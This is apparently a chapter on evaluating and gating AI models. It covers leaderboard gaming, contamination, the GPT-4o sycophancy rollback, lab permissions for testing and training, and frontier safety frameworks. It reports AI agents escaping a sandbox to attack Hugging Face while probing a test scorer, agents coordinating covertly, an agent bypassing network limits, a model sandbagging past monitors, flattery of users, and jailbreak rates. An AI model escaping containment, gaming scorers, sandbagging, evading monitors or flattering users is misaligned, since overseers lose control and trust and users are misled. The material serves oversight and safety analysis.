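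LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and no Arena data. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes arrived. It also said that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that any developer could test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, complained that the site's first reply ignored the main problem, which was that developers could publish only their best score.

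The overlapping intervals don't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the luckier of two identical copies benefits from the noise those intervals reflect. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger. They work like fresh test questions, so the bias should fade as they come in. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena also planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. If the versions really differ, the winner's lead may be partly genuine, at least in pleasing Arena voters. However, the new votes help the public only if they are for the model that people can use.

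### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. Meta had published the weights of a different version.

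LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken the rules at the time. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version for developers to adapt.

LMArena also tested the published version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd by April 12, though the differences between models' scores were often marginal. The experimental version dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. If Meta had published a root hash with the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that its files did not match the ones tested.

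*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise Llama 4's scores on some benchmarks. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" (*You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder). LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen the testing himself.

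### Contaminated questions and unreliable graders

Some people also suspected Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it answers new questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had done this and attributed the uneven quality to services that were still setting the model up.

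Training on questions that only resemble those in a test can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different proportions of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to those on the Arena site. The model's win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have preferred the retrained model. That objection to the claim about the Arena is fair, but the experiment still gives reason for caution when training data resembles the test.

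The retailer trained version 12 on recent conversations. If its test questions come from the same conversations, version 12 has an advantage over version 11 that it won't have with new customers. A search for exact copies would miss reworded questions. Test questions from conversations that took place after the team collected its training data would be safer.

Testing two versions on 1,000 questions produces 2,000 answers to grade, so many teams use another AI model to grade them. Kaplan argues that a grader's mistakes matter less in a comparison than in a single score, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. But it doesn't cancel out if the grader can't detect the difference between the versions. A grader that lacks the returns policy may give full marks to a confident but wrong answer about refunds, so the retailer's staff should check a sample themselves, including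 some answers the grader marked as correct.

The team must also use the same version of the grader for both models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined graders from three model families. When the same version graded the same items twice, the two rankings usually had a correlation between 0.68 and 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Switching versions lowered the agreement further in all three families. If the retailer compares version 11's old grades with version 12's grades from a newer grader, any difference may come from the change of grader. It should regrade both sets of answers with the same version.

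Simpler automatic grading can mislead too. The research firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected some Llama 4 answers because of how the models phrased them. The Decoder reported that after the firm began accepting "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

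On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an update that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem mainly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated May 2, explains how the update got through the company's review.

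OpenAI had run the update on fixed test sets covering subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who received the new model with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

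OpenAI then had to choose between the favorable measurements and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they use the product. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, even if its advice gets worse. OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together the changes may have weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

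By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Previously, it had mostly used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception to track progress, and the results had not usually blocked a launch. The company said that these problems, along with unreliability and bad personality traits, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would announce small updates and explain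 their known limitations.

Even a pass rule written in advance would have let the update through if it had used only the scores OpenAI had at the time. The rule must therefore let human testers hold a launch. A tester's comment that a model seems "slightly off" is too vague to decide a launch, but it is a good reason to look further. If one of the retailer's support staff dislikes how version 12 talks to customers, the team could hold the release, collect the conversations that caused the concern, and write new questions to test whether version 11 does the same thing.

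## Permission to test, keep training and use a model inside the lab

The retailer can compare versions 11 and 12 safely because both only answer questions, and customers never see a bad test answer. Developers of more capable models often give them tools during tests, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and let them work for hours with little supervision. A model working this way is an agent, and it can do damage before anyone has considered releasing it.

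An agent may act on systems outside its test. From the first checkpoint onwards, a thief may steal the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the developer uses a new model to help build the next one, an unnoticed flaw may carry over. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that more capable models are riskier to build and test inside the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

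A laboratory therefore needs to decide separately whether it may test a candidate, train it further, and use it for real work.

| Permission | What the model may do | What can go wrong | What the developer should verify first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Attempt set tasks in a closed environment | It reaches real systems, or dangerous results leak | Isolation, network limits, monitoring and a working stop |
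| Continue training | Attempt many more tasks while its weights change | It develops behaviour that earlier tests did not find | The same controls in the training environment, and recent results for a named checkpoint |
| Use internally | Work with employees' tools and data | It damages code, leaks secrets or weakens the systems that check it | Behaviour in realistic work, limits on access, and live monitoring |

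Before the first test, the developer has almost no evidence about how the candidate behaves, so permission to test has to be based on the test environment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an unreleased model escaping its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked.

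The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public services at the time would have prevented the incident. This suggests that the agents in the test had weaker protections than the ones customers used. Weaker protections can be justified, because testers who want to know what a model can do at its most dangerous have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The test environment then has to provide most of the protection, which it failed to do in July.

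Even a contained test can produce something dangerous. While OpenAI was testing Astra, a later model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident, the model found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack inside the test. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fix such flaws, any test log that describes them needs protection, much as the model's weights do.

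### What to verify before the first test

Suppose the retailer wants to test version 12 with a tool that issues refunds, so it connects the model to a copy of the payment system that holds pretend money. If an engineer leaves the live system's password in the settings, the test can pay out real money even though everyone believes it is isolated. The team can check for this mistake without running the model by having an ordinary program try to reach the live system from inside the test environment, where every attempt should fail. The same check should cover other agents in the test, since the agents in July had a way to communicate.

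Some tests need some network access. An agent learning to search the web needs something to search, so its developer has to list the permitted sites and block the rest. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a search-based training task exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Logging every outside connection would help staff notice such a gap, but only if someone reads the log or a program raises an alarm.

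Monitoring has to cover tests and training as well as products. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) says the company now monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and alert a security team that can interrupt risky work. This depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is about to do. A developer can measure part of a monitor's reliability by running it on records of known bad behaviour and counting how many it catches, but the result covers only the kinds of behaviour in those records.

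The developer also needs to rehearse stopping a test. Staff should start a harmless run with as many agents as the real test will use, order it to stop, and time how long the last agent takes to stop working. Someone other than the researcher who wants the results should be able to give the order. A fast stop would have helped little with the July attack, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until the attack was over.

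These checks apply to one environment with one set of settings, so the developer should record the settings with the candidate's root hash. If the developer tests a much more capable candidate, it needs to repeat the checks, because the new model may exploit a gap that the old one couldn't. Outside testers' machines need checking too. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to the partners who run its riskier tests.

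### What a clean test result is worth

After the incident, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. The test was a honeypot, a trap that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. When run without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests. OpenAI reported that Astra made no attempts.

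In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and OpenAI watched what the model did next. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer approach, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to get around the reviewer. OpenAI said Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large and encouraging, but zero failures in testing don't rule out rare ones. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 such tests, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

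Even a 0.1% rate can make an attack likely when developers run many agents at once. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of attacking something, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. Agents that can communicate aren't independent, so one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and more honeypots of the same kind wouldn't reveal that.

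### OpenAI's training pauses

Training can be as dangerous as testing because developers now do much of it through reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. If the tasks involve tools, the model is acting as an agent throughout. Its weights are also changing, so a honeypot result from one checkpoint may not hold for another saved a few days later.

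OpenAI stopped parts of this work several times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Condition for continuing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Meeting the controls | Work continued where the controls were in place |
| Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Smaller-scale work resumed after two weeks |
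| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment | Restarted August 28 |
| From September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Unclear at the end of November |

The August 7 decision came the morning after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the most serious level of cyber ability in its safety policy. OpenAI did not wait to confirm that Astra had reached that level. This was sensible because proving a dangerous ability can take weeks of further testing, and that testing also needs the stronger controls.

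During the two-week pause, OpenAI tightened security in its research environments, had more staff attack its defences, and extended its monitoring. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company then planned to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and collect evidence of alignment before resuming the largest run. Alignment means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Starting with small runs is reasonable because a developer that stops all training learns little about how training changes the model.

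OpenAI said it restarted the large run once new requirements were in place, while still holding back some smaller experiments. It did not publish a list of the requirements or any results showing that the run met them. The run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, but the honeypot results described the existing version. They could support a decision to start the run, but not approval of every model it might produce.

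In the chatbot case, on September 20, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. Whatever OpenAI had required in August did not prevent another agent from getting out within a month. Webtekno wrote at the end of November that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

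A better gate for training would specify the starting checkpoint, how far the run may go, and which results would stop it early. For example, the developer might allow 1,000 weight updates, then test the new checkpoint before allowing another 1,000. OpenAI may have internal rules like these, but outsiders can't tell from a restart date.

### Making a safety case for a training run

A safety case is a developer's argument that a particular use is acceptably safe, with each claim linked to evidence. For the next 1,000 training updates, the main claim might be that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the laboratory. The supporting claims could be that the agents can't reach outside systems, that monitors would detect an attempt, that staff could stop it in time, and that thieves couldn't get the weights. The developer must also explain why these claims together are enough, which a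 checklist doesn't require. Reviewers can then challenge the reasoning as well as the individual results.

The case for permission often assumes that protections fail independently. Suppose isolation fails in 1 of every 100 runs, and the monitor misses 1 in 10 escapes. If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 1 of every 1,000 runs. But a single network mistake could both open a route out and stop traffic from reaching the monitor. If half of all isolation failures also cut off the monitor's traffic, the monitor would miss 55% of escapes, and an escape would go unnoticed in about 1 of every 180 runs. The original estimate would then be more than five times too low, even if the tests of each protection were perfectly accurate.

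On November 30, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for a similar burden of proof across the industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal built on a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold requires.

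OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate during training, which makes it attractive as a tripwire, but it is a poor substitute for testing what the model can do. According to Webtekno, Pachocki accepts that laboratories would find their figures hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning. The figures are hard to compare partly because different tokenizers divide the same text into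 different pieces. Webtekno also reports that OpenAI's supporting data came from its own internal code, so outsiders couldn't check it, and that Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce the limits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed measures including compulsory risk assessments, which would cover internal training runs. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of these assessments but asks who would conduct them and decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that any rule could stop a determined company from writing a report that meets the requirements without revealing much. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety document to satisfy a California law while keeping a different one as its real policy.

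His objection applies equally to safety cases. The developer chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and knows which unfavourable results it left out. An auditor can find a gap in the argument more easily than a missing experiment. Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, and thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would know when that had happened. A safety case could provide that explanation if it named the results that would make its main claim false.

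### Letting employees use the model

A model that passes its tests in a closed environment may still be unsafe on an employee's computer, because employees have passwords, private data and permission to change the company's software. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sarcastic write-up of Amodei's essay, notes that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. Some of that code could test or monitor the next Claude. A subtle error in it could make a later gate less reliable, and the gate's reviewers would have no reason to suspect the earlier model.

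The developer can start with a small group of employees and limit what the model can change. For instance, if the retailer's engineers use version 12 to help write software, it might only suggest changes, which a person must accept, and have no access to the tests for evaluating version 13. Staff should compare its suggestions with the current model's before giving it more freedom. They also need a way to find and undo its earlier changes, because restoring the old model doesn't remove faulty code the new one has already written.

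OpenAI monitors internal use with classifiers, programs that check a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. It said a similar system would automatically stop suspicious activity when customers used Astra, and warned them that the system might also stop legitimate work, especially long tasks. Inside a laboratory, such false alarms create pressure to loosen the monitor or exempt a busy team. A developer should treat either change as a new decision about internal use, because it gave its original approval on the assumption that the monitor was running.

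Anthropic announced three separate holds in November 2026, which news reports sometimes conflated. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) is mainly about training, despite its headline. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November until at least January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker says the releases would wait until Anthropic was better at detecting misuse.

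Ending each of these holds requires different evidence. Better misuse detection could justify a release to strangers, but it would show little about whether a model is safe for Anthropic's engineers to use. The word "full" suggests that some employees could already use the delayed model, which would give Anthropic evidence from real work before a wider rollout.

Anthropic postponed pretraining mostly for security reasons. Nolan reports that the company wanted more time to protect the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, outsiders can't judge how much safer the weights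 have become. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, so the company will again decide for itself when to begin.

### Making a new model wait

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers needed to improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In a November essay, he applied this argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He believes models can't yet build their successors without people, but may soon be able to.

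Anthropic's first measure is a trial waiting period of 14 days. It applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During this period, staff may not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though Freedom Bunker reports an exemption for safety work. The rule does not ban every internal use and doesn't specify what the company must find out before the wait ends.

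Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which, according to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's essay says nothing about controlling the officials with this power. He also argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out competitors. Making the agency publish its reasons and letting developers appeal could partly address his first objection. The second is weaker against a wait that applies only to frontier models, though the effect would depend on who defines the frontier.

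A wait sets researchers back by less than its full length, because they can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets them back by w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Waiting period | Setback if the new model makes research 20% faster | Setback if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 days | 7 days |
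| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The setback is largest when the new model speeds up research most, which is also when the developer has most reason to study it first. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure covers all AI help, so a single new model probably adds less than the right-hand column assumes. The setbacks still add up over several generations. Lotz quotes Amodei calling even a one-off delay of six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits on its own also can't be sure that its rivals will wait, which is the best argument for a legal rule.

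A developer could escape a waiting rule by changing what it calls a new model. It might describe a new checkpoint as a minor update to one that has already completed the wait, or train in many small steps so that no single step appears to advance the frontier. This is a practical problem, since Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and November 18. A rule would have to specify whether each of those starts a new wait. Comparing every new checkpoint with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the previous checkpoint, would prevent small steps from adding up unnoticed.

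A rule could also start the waiting period when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, who wouldn't need the weights. The hash would still match if the checkpoint were renamed but not if it were trained further, so the filing would settle disputes about which version had waited and since when.

Filing a hash would not prevent every evasion. A developer could file a hash for each checkpoint as training produced it, wait 14 days without studying any of them, and then pick the best. The auditor should therefore count the 14 days from when testing of the chosen checkpoint begins. The auditor also can't tell from a hash whether researchers are using the model early. Detecting that would require research systems to record the hash of every model they load, and the auditor to have access to those records. Even a small change produces a new hash, so the rule would need a quick route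 for edits that tests show to be harmless.

The safety exemption is harder to police, because the same work can make a model safer and more capable. OpenAI credits part of Astra's improved alignment to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning, which could plausibly make a model better at its tasks too. If a new model spent its 14 days improving the grader, its developer could call that safety work and then use the grader to train a more capable successor. The exemption is still worth having, because a ban on safety work would waste much of the time the wait is meant to provide. A developer could limit the loophole by keeping any tools the new model produces out of capability training until the wait is over.

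Some problems take longer than two weeks to appear. If version 12 wrongly tells customers that they have 60 days to return an item when they have 30, the first complaints may not arrive for more than a month. A fault in software written by a new model can also go unnoticed until another team changes something months later. A longer wait would catch more of these problems, but only if people used the model for realistic work during that time. Before the wait begins, the developer should list the tests it intends to run and how long each will take, because a 14-day wait would end before a three-week test finished.

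## Deciding whether outsiders may use a hosted model

Before opening a hosted model to customers, a developer needs to know how much harm the model could do if misused and how hard its protections are to defeat. Employees who try a new model have signed contracts and work on machines their company can monitor. Customers may number in the millions, and a few of them will want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

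The largest developers have published rules for this decision, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The developer measures the model's dangerous abilities and compares them with capability thresholds, the levels at which its policy requires stronger protections. If the model has reached a threshold, the developer chooses safeguards, tests them by attacking them, estimates the remaining risk, and records who approved the release. The retailer's support model is unlikely to approach such a threshold, so this section mainly uses the example of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

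### Three frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned protections, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger that remains. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case for each threshold a model has reached.

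| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | CB-2: helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm |
| Required safeguard | Protections that sufficiently minimise the risk | Protections in the roadmap, with the remaining risk assessed in a report | Protections that a safety case shows to be adequate |
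| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's governance bodies |
| Does failure compel a delay? | Yes, for release, and at Critical for unsafe development work too | Not for development, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Yes, for general release |

The last row makes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's commitments look firmer than they are. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its own safeguards more protective. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers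 adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their protections depend on what competitors do.

The dates in the table matter because companies revise these documents. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Astra's reviewers still used the April 2025 definition of Critical.

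### Measuring ability with the safeguards off

Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so testers switch off the outer safeguards and try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They give the model good tools, clear prompts, plenty of time and several attempts. Sometimes they also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can distort a result. OpenAI used four biology tests to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice with a known biological threat. It based an indicative threshold for each test on the performance of human experts. It also calculated an upper bound on the ordinary score by counting every refusal as correct.

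| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's ability could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, a range that includes the threshold. OpenAI counted the test as passed, bringing Astra's total to three of four tests, and treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI was also considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed, because models may now score too well for the results to be informative.

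For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four harder tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all of them. The helpful-only version did slightly better than Astra on two and slightly worse on a third. OpenAI was sensible to test both, because the helpful-only version was trained separately and its scores only estimate what Astra could do without refusals.

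The time a test allows can matter as much as the model's refusals. In one cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The model took 29 hours to break into a browser, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure.

OpenAI describes all such results as a lower bound, because better prompts or further training could reveal more. A newer reason for caution is that when OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag", it did so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. A low score from a model this capable is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, although the sandbagging result doesn't show that Astra held back in the capability tests, where nobody had asked it to.

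### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Help Net Security stressed in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Uncertainty counted against the candidate, as it did under the non-inferiority rule for version 12.

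Astra's first strong result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests models on attacking 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

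Even uncontaminated questions about known flaws can't show whether a model meets a threshold that concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. It also took full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

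On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The decision required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described successful attacks on two. Choosing the higher classification was reasonable, because classifying Astra too low could put such a tool in criminals' hands.

A more serious worry is that a model could do great damage before it reaches the threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and said that Critical sounded extremely high. For instance, a model that made human attackers ten times as productive might meet neither condition for Critical. Models behind an API are less of a concern, according to the post, because a developer can withdraw them once misuse becomes clear.

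### Choosing safeguards and attacking them

OpenAI planned for both misuse of Astra and harmful actions that nobody asked Astra to take. To guard against misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that monitor the conversation and the model's internal activity. The classifiers can block an answer before the user sees it, and OpenAI can also restrict or ban an account. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on training and on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

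In OpenAI's most quoted safeguard result, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol), so the improvement is real on this set. But attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage in the comparison. On a similar set about high-risk biology, it refused only 5.8%. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which helps check that Astra learned more than a list of known tricks.

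A refusal rate per request can give a false sense of security, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Other layers have to interrupt the series. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the developer bans the account after a failed one. Then:

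chance of success before a ban = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 8.5% and an invented d of 30%, the attacker succeeds about 24% of the time. An attacker who can open five accounts succeeds about 74% of the time, so a ban achieves little unless the developer can also stop people from coming back. Attackers' real success rates against Astra should be lower, because OpenAI measured the 91.5% with its classifiers switched off.

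To test the layers together, OpenAI ran automated attacks that used at least 200,000 GPU-hours. The attacking programs could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't see. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on ExploitBench, but the search found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and was still testing them when it released the model. It expects some general-purpose jailbreaks to remain and aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find.

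OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3 and kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend some of these functions to approved defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept attack with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

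A result for "GPT-6 Astra" therefore means little without the type of access. The ExploitBench score that OpenAI published on September 1 came from Daybreak Blue access, so it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Likewise, the low completion rates for standard access don't show what a thief could do with a stolen Daybreak account.

### Did Astra stay within its instructions?

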